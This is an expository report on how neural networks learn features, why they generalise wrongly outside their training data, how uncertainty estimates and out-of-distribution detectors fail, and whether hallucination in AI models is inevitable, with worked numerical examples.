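# Features learned from data, unwarranted generalisation and hallucination in AI systems

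## What learned features, generalisation and hallucination are

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer collects inputs with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs closely match those answers. The model is useful only if it also does well on inputs outside the examples, which researchers call generalisation. To generalise, it has to use some property of the input, and training determines which one. A property that worked on the examples may fail elsewhere, and the model then often returns an answer that looks as sound as any other. People commonly call such an answer a hallucination when it is plausible but false.

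### How a network comes by its features

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes the task of sorting photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the task is to find a function that turns those numbers into 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. A neural network is one such function. It passes the numbers through layers of simple calculations, and adjustable numbers called weights determine how much each result counts in the next layer.

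Training begins with weights that produce poor answers. A loss function, J, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight θ would lower the loss, and replaces θ with θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where ε is a small step size. It repeats this many times. Developers keep some labelled pictures out of training as a test set, because a network could score perfectly on the training pictures by memorising them.

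The network learns features through this procedure, although no engineer designs them or tells it to look for whiskers or ears. A feature is a property of the input that a trained model computes and uses for its output, whether or not a person would name it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explained that in image networks the first layer typically responds to edges at particular orientations, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of familiar objects.

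Engineers used to design features by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning and games, describes people going through the examples one by one and writing small algorithms to recognise lines, squares, circles and angles. Even where a learning algorithm took over afterwards, it learned only how much weight to give each feature on a fixed list. Kernel models still work this way, and *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) treats their fixed features as the main difference between them and deep networks, whose features depend on the data.

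A person who picks features uses knowledge from outside the data. An ornithologist asked to tell ducks from pigeons would choose the bill and the feet, and would have a reason to expect both to work in any photograph. A network learns a feature because it reduces the loss on the training data, without any such reason to expect it to work elsewhere. Learned features replaced hand-picked ones anyway because they performed better. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, recall that a deep network almost halved the error rate in the 2012 ImageNet competition, which involved a thousand classes of object, and that computer vision researchers then quickly dropped hand-engineered methods. How networks learn their features is still poorly understood, according to Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*.

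### Patterns that hold only where the data came from

Gradient descent will use any pattern that lowers the loss. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a network trained to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in them, so the network can get most labels right from the background alone. The labels don't specify that it should use the bird instead. Training also tends to favour the background if it is easier to learn than the bird's shape, or less noisy. The network then mislabels a landbird standing in front of a lake.

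The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, an association that is real in the training data but does not determine the right answer in the case at hand. This link exists in nature, while others come from the way people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and on none of the others. Statisticians use the term more broadly, for any correlation that is not causal. The link between the tide and the brightness of the night is spurious in this sense, since both follow the phase of the moon, but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that it is stable and could be quite useful. Relying on a correlation becomes a problem when it no longer holds.

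An ice-cream stand can illustrate the other terms. Suppose the owner records temperature and sales on summer days between 15 and 30 °C and fits a straight line that predicts 100 cones at 15 °C and 20 more for each further degree. The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples came, here summer days in that temperature range. Predicting 200 cones for a day at 20 °C is interpolation, because the input lies among the examples. Extrapolation is giving an answer for inputs of a kind the training data do not cover, such as a January day at 0 °C. That day is also an out-of-distribution input, meaning one from a different population than the training examples. The line predicts minus 200 cones for it, which is impossible. For a day at 42 °C the line predicts 640, which looks reasonable, although the owner has no record of what customers do in such heat. If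 the owner also counts the sunglasses in the queue, the count will track sales all summer but mislead on a bright, freezing morning.

A model can correctly go beyond its training examples. Xu (2025) observes in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that no training set contains every possible sum. A model that can add therefore has to produce answers that were not in its training data, and the rule of addition holds for those too. Generalisation becomes unwarranted when a model applies a learned pattern to cases where nothing in the data shows that it holds. The answer may still be right by luck, but the training data alone cannot show in advance whether it will be.

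An ordinary test set does little to expose the problem, since it usually comes from the same population as the training examples. Bengio and colleagues note that machine learning theorists long assumed that all future cases would come from that population too, and that the best systems tend to perform worse in the field than in the laboratory. More varied training data help. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, handles unfamiliar kinds of picture far better than older classifiers did, and researchers mostly credit the variety of its training data. But *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that adding pictures from a new visual domain did not always help with classes of object missing from that domain. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also acknowledges that nobody can collect data from every domain a model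 might encounter.

### What counts as a hallucination

Here, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported output presented as if it were sound. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, considers the word's implied comparison with human perception misleading, since these models do not consciously perceive anything, but keeps the word because it is already widely used.

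Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In summarisation, it came to cover any statement the source did not support, even a true one. With language models, it usually means fluent text that is factually wrong. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for the address replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher in summarisation might count that as a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering might not. The paper proposes that anyone measuring hallucination should specify the reference that decides what is true, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least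 one of its claims is false by that reference.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also require a hallucination to be a confident error, because an answer of "I don't know" at least gives the reader a warning. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had made that distinction in their own work. A published hallucination rate may therefore include expressions of uncertainty as well as confident errors.

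In medical and scientific imaging, the reference is the object in the scanner, and the software works from a measurement of it that is often noisy or incomplete. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses "hallucination" for content that the reconstruction adds or amplifies, that looks like meaningful structure, and that the measurement does not justify. This excludes plain blurring. Researchers disagree about missing structures. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) counts the removal of real structures as hallucination, while Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging*, class omissions as general errors. A reader can look up a chatbot's claim, but a false detail in an image may be detectable only by comparison with a reference scan,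 as Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) stress in *Hallucinations in medical devices*.

### False memory and false generalisation

Xu distinguishes false memorisation, where a wrong answer contradicts something in the training data, from false generalisation, where it extends a pattern to a case the data never covered. Both are separate from knowledge that has gone out of date. False memorisation can in principle be corrected by further training, since the right answer is on record. False generalisation can't be corrected this way, because no finite set of examples guarantees that the next case will be right. A model could avoid it by declining every question whose answer it had not stored, but a model given 1+1=2 and x*2=x+x would then have to decline to work out 1*2. Adding a second model to catch the errors doesn't solve the problem, because that model also has to generalise.

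Sorting real errors this way takes some detective work. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched training text for the sources of false statements by language models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The results varied by subject:

- When models wrote code that imported software packages which do not exist, between 38% and 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, did appear in the training text. Some were names of files inside somebody's own project.
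- When models gave US senators the wrong college, the right one was commonly in the text.
- When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely occurred in the same document, so there was probably no account of a meeting to copy.

Of the models traced, only OLMo had public training data. For the others, the researchers searched public collections of web text as a stand-in, so the percentages are approximate.

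The senators example also shows where the distinction blurs. A model may not learn a fact well enough to reproduce it, even when the fact is in the training text. If the model then names a college typical of senators from that state, its answer contradicts the data and counts as false memory by Xu's test, even though the model reached it by generalising. From here on, this report focuses on errors that models make by applying a pattern too broadly.

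### Uncertainty, calibration and AUROC

A model that could detect when its predictions were unreliable would do far less harm with such errors. Its ability to do so depends on which kind of uncertainty it measures. Hanada gives the example of a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If p is the probability of heads, the chance of that result is 1140·p¹⁷·(1−p)³, which is largest at p = 0.85, but values from about 0.7 to 0.95 also fit the tosses reasonably well. Doubt about where in that range p lies is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more or better data. After 1,700 heads in 2,000 tosses, the plausible range would shrink to roughly 0.83 to 0.87, but the next toss would still have about a 15% chance of landing tails. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so further tosses will not reduce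 it. Extrapolation is a problem of epistemic uncertainty, so a model that reports only aleatoric uncertainty can make very confident predictions where it has no data at all.

A model is calibrated if, over many answers, its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give the example of a system that reads eye scans. If the system is calibrated, about eight out of ten scans that it rates as having an 80% chance of disease will show a diseased retina. A calibrated model can still make confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 10 will be wrong, and those 10 will have the same stated confidence as the correct answers.

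A model can also be calibrated on average but overconfident on some kinds of question. Suppose 50 of those questions are familiar and the model gets all of them right, while the other 50 are unfamiliar and it gets 40 right. The total of 90 out of 100 matches its stated confidence, but one in five of its unfamiliar answers is wrong. If the share of unfamiliar questions then rises, its accuracy falls below 90% and it is no longer calibrated. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that is trained in San Francisco and encounters snow when sent to Boston in winter. A model calibrated on its old data is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully.

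How well a score separates wrong answers from right ones is a different question from calibration. Researchers often measure it with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose an error detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The model that put 90% on everything would have an AUROC of 0.5 despite its calibration, because every pair would tie.

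Accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUROC. As Hanada points out, if 99% of patients have no cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate but misses everyone who has it. Its AUROC is 0.5. Even when the AUROC is good, someone must still choose the score at which to raise an alarm, and a lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

Hallucination detectors may also miss the errors that readers most need help spotting. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, the detectors flagged answers that already expressed doubt more often than they flagged confident errors. So each of the following cases, from a fitted line to medical scans, protein structures and language models, raises three questions: what did the model learn, why did that not carry over to new cases, and did an uncertainty estimate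 flag the error?

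## A model asked about cases its training data leave open

The simplest of these cases involves no neural network. Suppose someone measures a quantity y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, gets 0, 1, 2 and 3, and wants to predict y at x = 10. The rule y = x fits all four measurements and gives 10. The rule y = x + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)/24 fits them equally well and gives 220. The extra term is zero at each measured point because one of its four factors is zero there, but at x = 10 it is 10·9·8·7/24 = 210.

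If another number c replaces 1/24, the prediction at x = 10 becomes 10 + 5,040c, so by choosing c we can get a rule that fits the measurements perfectly and gives any answer there. A fifth measurement at x = 4 would separate the two original rules, which give 4 and 5 there, but a term with the further factor (x−4) would create the same problem with five points. The choice of rule matters much less between the measurements in this example. The two original rules differ by only about 0.02 at x = 1.5.

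Most people would bet on 10, and they would probably be right. They would choose it because simple rules have often worked before, and that knowledge comes from outside the four measurements.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this point to every learning algorithm. Wolpert and Schaffer proved versions of it in the 1990s, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. An algorithm learns which of six bowls are tasty and has to predict whether the other two are. Both of those could be tasty, or neither, or only the first, or only the second. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets both bowls right in one of these four cases, one bowl right in two cases, and neither right in the remaining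 case. If all four cases are equally likely, its expected error is one half, the same as a coin toss.

The general theorem extends this result to any finite set of inputs with yes-or-no labels. If every possible labelling has equal weight, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on the inputs outside its training set. An algorithm that always predicts the opposite of the pattern it has seen therefore does as well, on average, as one that follows the pattern.

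This result depends on the equal weighting. If every labelling is equally likely, the six known bowls carry no information about the other two, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the assumption amounts to stipulating that learning is impossible. The theorem therefore leaves open that some algorithms are better than others in the actual world. It shows that no algorithm can do better than guessing in every possible world, and that one which does better in ours must favour some patterns over others, a preference researchers call an inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that even scientists' preference for routine precautions such as cross-validation, which means choosing between models by their results on held-out data, must correspond to a bias towards some kinds of problem.

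Many algorithms take their bias as an explicit input. A person who fits a straight line has told the algorithm to consider only straight lines, and learning theory can then guarantee a result close to the best line. If the true relationship is a straight line, the four measurements do determine the answer at x = 10. Otherwise even the best line may give a wrong answer there, and the algorithm does not check whether the assumption holds.

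Real problems are also far from a random sample of all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures structure by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short program. At most about one random string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. The labels in real datasets compress well, and neural networks favour such data. Even before training, language models gave higher probability to simple number sequences. When the researchers rearranged tables of airline delays and online clicks into the shape of images, networks designed for photographs still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already argued in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under reasonable assumptions, one general bias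 towards simplicity is enough for good performance on all structured problems.

This helps explain why machine learning works as often as it does, but it doesn't show which rule holds at x = 10. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems that an algorithm cannot learn from out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails.

### A learned feature that stops working

The same gap appears when a model could rely on different features. Suppose two gauges measure the height of water above or below a mark, one in yards (x1) and the other in feet (x2). The correct answer, y, is the height in yards, so y = x1. Both gauges work throughout the training data, so x2 = 3·x1 in every example. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the two readings, w1·x1 + w2·x2.

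On the training data this equals (w1 + 3·w2)·x1, so every pair of weights with w1 + 3·w2 = 1 is perfect. Now suppose a wiring fault flips the sign of the second gauge, so that a height of one yard produces the readings (1, −3). The pairs of weights that agreed in training no longer agree:

| Weights (w1, w2) | Prediction at (1, 3) | Prediction at (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1/3) | 1 | −1 |
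| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 |
| (−2, 1) | 1 | −5 |

Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the third pair. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. Since x2 is always three times x1, w2 always moves three times as far as w1, and the weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3 until they reach (0.1, 0.3). At (1, 3), the first gauge then contributes 0.1 to the prediction and the second contributes 0.9. The second gauge contributes more because its readings are larger, regardless of whether it is reliable. After the fault, the model predicts −0.8, but the correct value is 1.

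A million more examples from before the fault would not narrow the choice of weights, because they would all satisfy x2 = 3·x1. A single example with the readings (1, −3) and the answer 1 would leave (1, 0) as the only pair that fits every example. Without such an example, a preference for simplicity could favour either (0.1, 0.3), which has the smallest sum of squared weights, or (1, 0), which uses fewer gauges.

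A common way to detect likely mistakes is to train several copies of a model, called an ensemble, from different random starting weights and measure how far their predictions spread. Here the spread would greatly understate the error. Suppose each starting weight has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Training moves the weights only in the direction (1, 3), so each copy keeps whatever random component it started with at right angles to that direction. The copies agree exactly on all the training data. At (1, −3), their predictions have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1·6/√10, or about 0.19. The truth is 1.8 away from that mean, which is more than nine standard deviations.

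The ensemble members' slight disagreement is a hint, since they agreed perfectly before. But the engineer's choice of starting weights determines the size of that disagreement. With a starting standard deviation of 1, the predictions would have spread by 1.9, and the truth would have been within one standard deviation. Nothing in the training data favours one setting over the other.

### What networks do outside their data

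In larger networks, too, the output for a case the training data leave open can depend on chance. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small networks on just two kinds of example, input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1. The networks differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They all handled 0 and 1 correctly, but each behaved differently on inputs between the two. When the researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, so that the examples spread into the gap, the networks became much more predictable there.

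Many networks continue in a straight line beyond the range of their training data. A popular building block, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a network of ReLUs can only join straight pieces together. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) gives the example of a network that learns y = x² from inputs between −3 and 3. It fits the curve there with many short pieces, and the last piece, with a slope of about 6, continues indefinitely. At x = 6, the line 6x − 9 gives 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as x increases.

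The activation function determines the kind of error. With sigmoids, which flatten out for large inputs, the network's predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELUs, which are standard in language models, a network gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. All these networks fitted the training region almost exactly. Continuing in a straight line can also give the right answer. A ReLU network that learns y = |x| from data on both sides of zero remains nearly perfect far outside the training region, because the true rule is also made of straight pieces.

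Networks with many inputs often do something else. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that predictions tended to drift towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was often close to the best answer a model could give without looking at the input. For a network that predicts a number and learns from its squared errors, that is the average of the training answers. (How confident classifiers are far from their data is a subject for the next section.)

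Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a signal that weakens inside the network. The weights respond strongly to the patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the biases, which are constants the network adds whatever the input is. The output these constants produced together was close to the best constant answer. The drift has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when to expect it.

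Engineers can sometimes use this drift to make a network more cautious. In one set of experiments, a network predicted the reward for each possible choice: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any one of them without using the input earns −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on its constants will abstain. Without such a design, a constant prediction may be harder to spot than a straight line that continues far outside the usual range because, as Rocha and colleagues note, a plausible value in the middle of the range arouses less suspicion.

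### Error bars and what they assume

A network can also learn to output an error bar with each prediction. But Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) point out in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* that, because the error bar is also learned, it behaves arbitrarily where there are no training data. To fix this, they generate artificial inputs just outside the data and train the network to report a chosen level of uncertainty there. This gave more sensible error bars, though the engineer again supplies that level.

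Other methods derive the error bar from something besides a single network's output. An ensemble's error bar comes from disagreement among its members, as in the gauge example, so it works only if they don't all make the same errors. Networks that share a design often do. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble on a quantity that falls with the square of the distance and tested it at greater distances. The members all continued in nearly the same straight line, and they disagreed by only about a tenth of their error.

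Bayesian methods start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate rule. They then raise the probability of rules that predicted the data well and lower that of the others. The result is called the posterior, and the spread of its predictions is the error bar. For the gauges, a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight gives exactly the ensemble's answer, −0.8 with an error bar of 0.19. Raising the standard deviation to 1 makes the error bar ten times as wide.

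The main assumption is that the prior includes the truth, or something close to it. Müller and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can happen when it doesn't. Their prior allows only a 30% or a 60% chance of heads and treats the two as equally likely. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of 60%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, they are about 800 to 1, so more data have increased the support for a wrong answer. The researchers argue that large networks approximate a posterior of this kind, with the training data acting as the prior. For inputs outside the training distribution, the formula for the posterior divides zero by zero, so there is nothing for the network to approximate.

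Conformal prediction can put error bars on the predictions of any model, however poor, without assuming anything about the rule itself. An engineer sets aside, say, 99 labelled cases, runs the finished model on them and sorts the errors by size. The 90th smallest error becomes the width of the error bar on each side of a new prediction. If the new case comes from the same population as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th.

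The assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the old ones. It fails for the faulty gauge because all the cases set aside date from before the fault. The model's errors on those cases are all zero, so the error bar around −0.8 has no width.

### Error bars tested out of range

Physicists have tried this on real data. The LHCb experiment at CERN identifies particles with detectors, and a neural network can simulate the detectors' response faster than a calculation from physical principles can. In *Generative models uncertainty estimation*, Anderlini, Chimpoesh and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on particles from one range of momentum and direction, then tested them in bands progressively further outside it. The networks had to reproduce how often the detector would mistake pions, a common type of particle, for kaons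 or muons. The researchers got one set of error bars from an ensemble trained to reward differences between its members, and another from dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and treats the results as an ensemble.

Most of the true values inside the training range fell within the error bars. The error bars widened outside that range, as they should, but were still too narrow in the furthest bands. For muons, the true rate continued the trend in the training data, and the error bars contained it in most bands. The error bars did worse for kaons, whose true rate fell at first and then rose again, which nobody could have predicted from the training data alone.

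Lagerquist, Ebert-Uphoff and other atmospheric scientists got a worse result, described in *Machine-learned Uncertainty Quantification Is Not Magic* (2023). They trained networks on real atmospheric data to calculate how sunlight passes through the atmosphere, using five methods for estimating uncertainty, then tested them on versions of the data with fictitious layers of cloud and ozone. All five methods failed completely on the altered data, where the errors were large and the error bars did not grow to match. Slightly altering the training data in the same directions gave the networks some evidence about what such changes do, and the error bars became much better, though still "somewhat concerning".

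The same methods can work well on more local problems. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, studied networks that replace slow calculations of particle collisions. Ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential regression, in which one network estimates its uncertainty without repeated sampling, all gave uncertainties that identified disturbances confined to small regions. Uncertainties that are useful for this purpose may still be far too small outside the range of the data.

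### Far away and still answerable

Declining every question far from the training data is too crude a safeguard, even though error bars can fail there. In the gauge example, if the true rule is a weighted sum of the two readings, the training data settle the answer at (100, 300), because every pair of weights that fits the data perfectly gives 100. They leave the answer at (1, −3) completely open, although that point is much closer to the data. Whether a question is open depends on the set of possible rules, which researchers call the hypothesis class.

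Rocha and colleagues argue that a model can reliably detect the limits of what it has learned only if it commits to an exact rule from a definite class. Their main experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²), which forms rings of waves around a centre. The training data were 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, and the test questions lay between 2.2 and 4. A search through formulas recovered the exact function. Because a sine wave repeats, many distant points have the same answer as a point inside the training region. At a distance of 2.8, for example, x² + y² is 7.84, and subtracting one full period of the wave gives 1.56, which the training data cover. Such a match existed for 56.3% of the test questions, and the formula answered these with almost no error.

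An ensemble of six neural networks was badly wrong on those questions, with errors more than four times as large as its members' disagreement. It was about equally wrong, and equally overconfident, on the other 43.7%. The questions that the repeating wave settled were on average further from the training data than the others, so a detector that classed nearby questions as answerable would have tended to pick the wrong ones. Its AUROC for identifying answerable questions was 0.69 in the wrong direction.

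The experiment supports the claim that how far a case lies from the training data is different from whether the data leave it open. It is weaker evidence that a system can discover its own limits, because the search could find the sine only if the researchers included it among the building blocks. When they took it out, the search returned a wrong formula with no warning, although someone could have noticed the error from the poor fit to the training data. Even a perfect fit would not have proved that the waves continue, because the training data covered only 61% of one period, and a function that matches the sine there but differs elsewhere would fit just as well. Rocha and colleagues accept that what the data determine always depends on the class of rules considered, and in their successful examples people supplied the right class.

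### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Researchers disagree about whether language models will always hallucinate if training data can't guarantee the answer to an open question. They disagree partly because they are asking different questions.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do, to prove that every model must hallucinate. (This is Ziwei Xu, not the Bowen Xu who distinguished false memorisation from false generalisation.) They count any output that differs from the single correct one as a hallucination. They number all models, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model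 is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all the earlier models, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Better training data or a better design cannot prevent this, because the argument applies whatever answers a model gives.

Bowen Xu accepts the proof's logic but doubts that it describes hallucination in practice. The proof assumes a world that contradicts the models, like a tester who insists that 1 + 1 is 3 as soon as the model has learned to answer 2. It also treats "I don't know" as an error and assumes infinitely many questions. Real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so a large enough training set could in theory contain them all.

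Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that the number of questions a model gets wrong is a less useful measure than the probability of a wrong answer. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards gets infinitely many questions wrong, but those questions come up only about one time in a million. The paper proves that some training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone wants, whatever the true answers are, provided there are enough training examples, their answers are correct, and they come from the same distribution as the later questions.

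The method in the proof is pure memorisation. It stores the answers to short questions and returns a blank for anything it has not seen. With an alphabet of 27 characters there are already about 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters, and the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Suzuki and colleagues do not propose to build such a system. They want to show that when real models hallucinate, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm, and that the computability proof does not explain it. On that point their argument succeeds. (A different proof, which a later section explains, sets a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts.)

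But their conditions don't cover new questions that come from a different population, which is where this section's examples go wrong. Bowen Xu argues that this is the normal situation for a system meant to handle any task, and calls it the open world. In an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a turkey fed at the same hour every day will expect food on the morning of its slaughter. An AI system exploring another planet can't count on conditions there matching those on Earth. In such a world some false generalisation is unavoidable, so there can be no guarantee against it. How often errors will happen is a separate question, and Xu acknowledges that they may be very rare in a narrow and stable field.

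A model can avoid errors by saying "I don't know", but *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some fields, a program that always responds and never errs must sometimes say this to questions that have a definite answer. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. A program could search for a proof and a disproof at the same time, but for a statement with neither it would search forever. No program can respond to every statement, say "yes" to all those with a proof and "no" to all those with a disproof, even if it may say "I don't know" to the rest. This limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, because a program can settle every statement in it. Like the other computability results, this one is about the worst case and gives no estimate of how often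 real models err.

To abstain well, a system also needs a way to tell which answers to withhold. A second model trained to do this may catch many errors, but Bowen Xu objects that a detector must generalise too. The particle physics and atmospheric results support this objection, because the error bars failed along with the predictions.

### When a computer can check the answer

A model can succeed on cases its training data leave open, even though nothing guarantees this in advance. In 2026 AI systems proved new mathematical theorems, including some that human experts had long tried to prove. No training set contained those proofs, so the models had to go beyond their examples.

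People could accept the results without trusting the models' generalisation, because the proofs were in a form that a computer could check step by step against fixed rules of logic. A model searching for a proof can try many wrong approaches, and its confidence in any of them may be misplaced, but the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. Xu's objection to detectors does not apply to the checker, which learned nothing from examples and so has no pattern to extend. Imamura's limit does not apply either, because checking a finished proof is routine even though deciding whether a statement has a proof can be impossible for any program.

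There is no equivalent of a proof checker for the faulty gauge. To find out that −0.8 is wrong, somebody has to measure the water again or know how the gauges work. Even in mathematics, a proof checker confirms only that the formal statement follows from its axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the problem they meant to solve.

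## An image classifier shown a kind of object it was never taught

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so if the object in the picture is not on the list, every answer it can give is wrong. Photographs have no equivalent of a proof checker, but researchers have built many detectors to recognise such pictures so that the system can abstain or pass them to a person. Most of these detectors use the classifier's own output or features, so they depend on what it has learned.

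Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of new pictures of these correctly. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by something like fur, and nothing in the training rewards it for learning what separates cats from dogs. When the researchers showed this network dogs, its features for them overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. A detector that measured how unusual the features were had an AUROC of 0.537 for picking out the dogs, barely better than guessing.

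### Detectors that use the output probabilities

A classifier's early layers turn a picture into a list of features, often several hundred numbers. For each class, the last layer then computes a weighted sum of these features, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a picture of a dog produces logits of 1 for airplane, 6 for cat and 2 for truck. The exponentials are about 2.7, 403.4 and 7.4, so the probability of "cat" is 403.4/413.5, or 97.6%. Softmax divides all the probability among these three classes and leaves none for "something else".

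The simplest detector takes the largest of these probabilities, max_c p_c, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and flags the picture as unfamiliar if the MSP falls below a chosen threshold. The dog picture above has an MSP of 97.6%, so the detector would probably accept it as a cat. MSP still performs competitively with far more elaborate methods.

MSP measures the model's uncertainty about which known label fits, but a detector must determine whether any known label fits. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) illustrates the difference with a classifier for cows and camels. If a photograph of one of these animals is too blurry to label, the model should be uncertain between the two, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A sharp photograph of a screwdriver calls for epistemic uncertainty, because the model was not trained on anything like it.

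Li and colleagues found that using a network's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar objects leads to errors in both directions. Many pictures in ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Networks trained on ImageNet were less certain about these pictures, even though the pictures came from the training distribution. Scores based on uncertainty separated them from pictures of unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the thousand classes, as about ordinary ImageNet pictures.

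The researchers also measured how many unfamiliar pictures are accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar pictures, MSP accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures on average.

### Detectors that use distance between features

Other detectors ignore the probabilities and measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. For each class c, an engineer averages the features of its training pictures to get a centre μ_c, and estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features vary in each direction. If φ is the list of features for a new picture, its squared distance from class c is:

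d_c² = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

The detector uses the distance to the nearest class and flags the picture if this distance is large. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose the cats are centred on (0, 0), and their two features vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture at (2, 0) has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, which is unremarkable. A picture at (0, 2) has the same straight-line distance from the centre, but its squared distance here is (2/0.5)² = 16.

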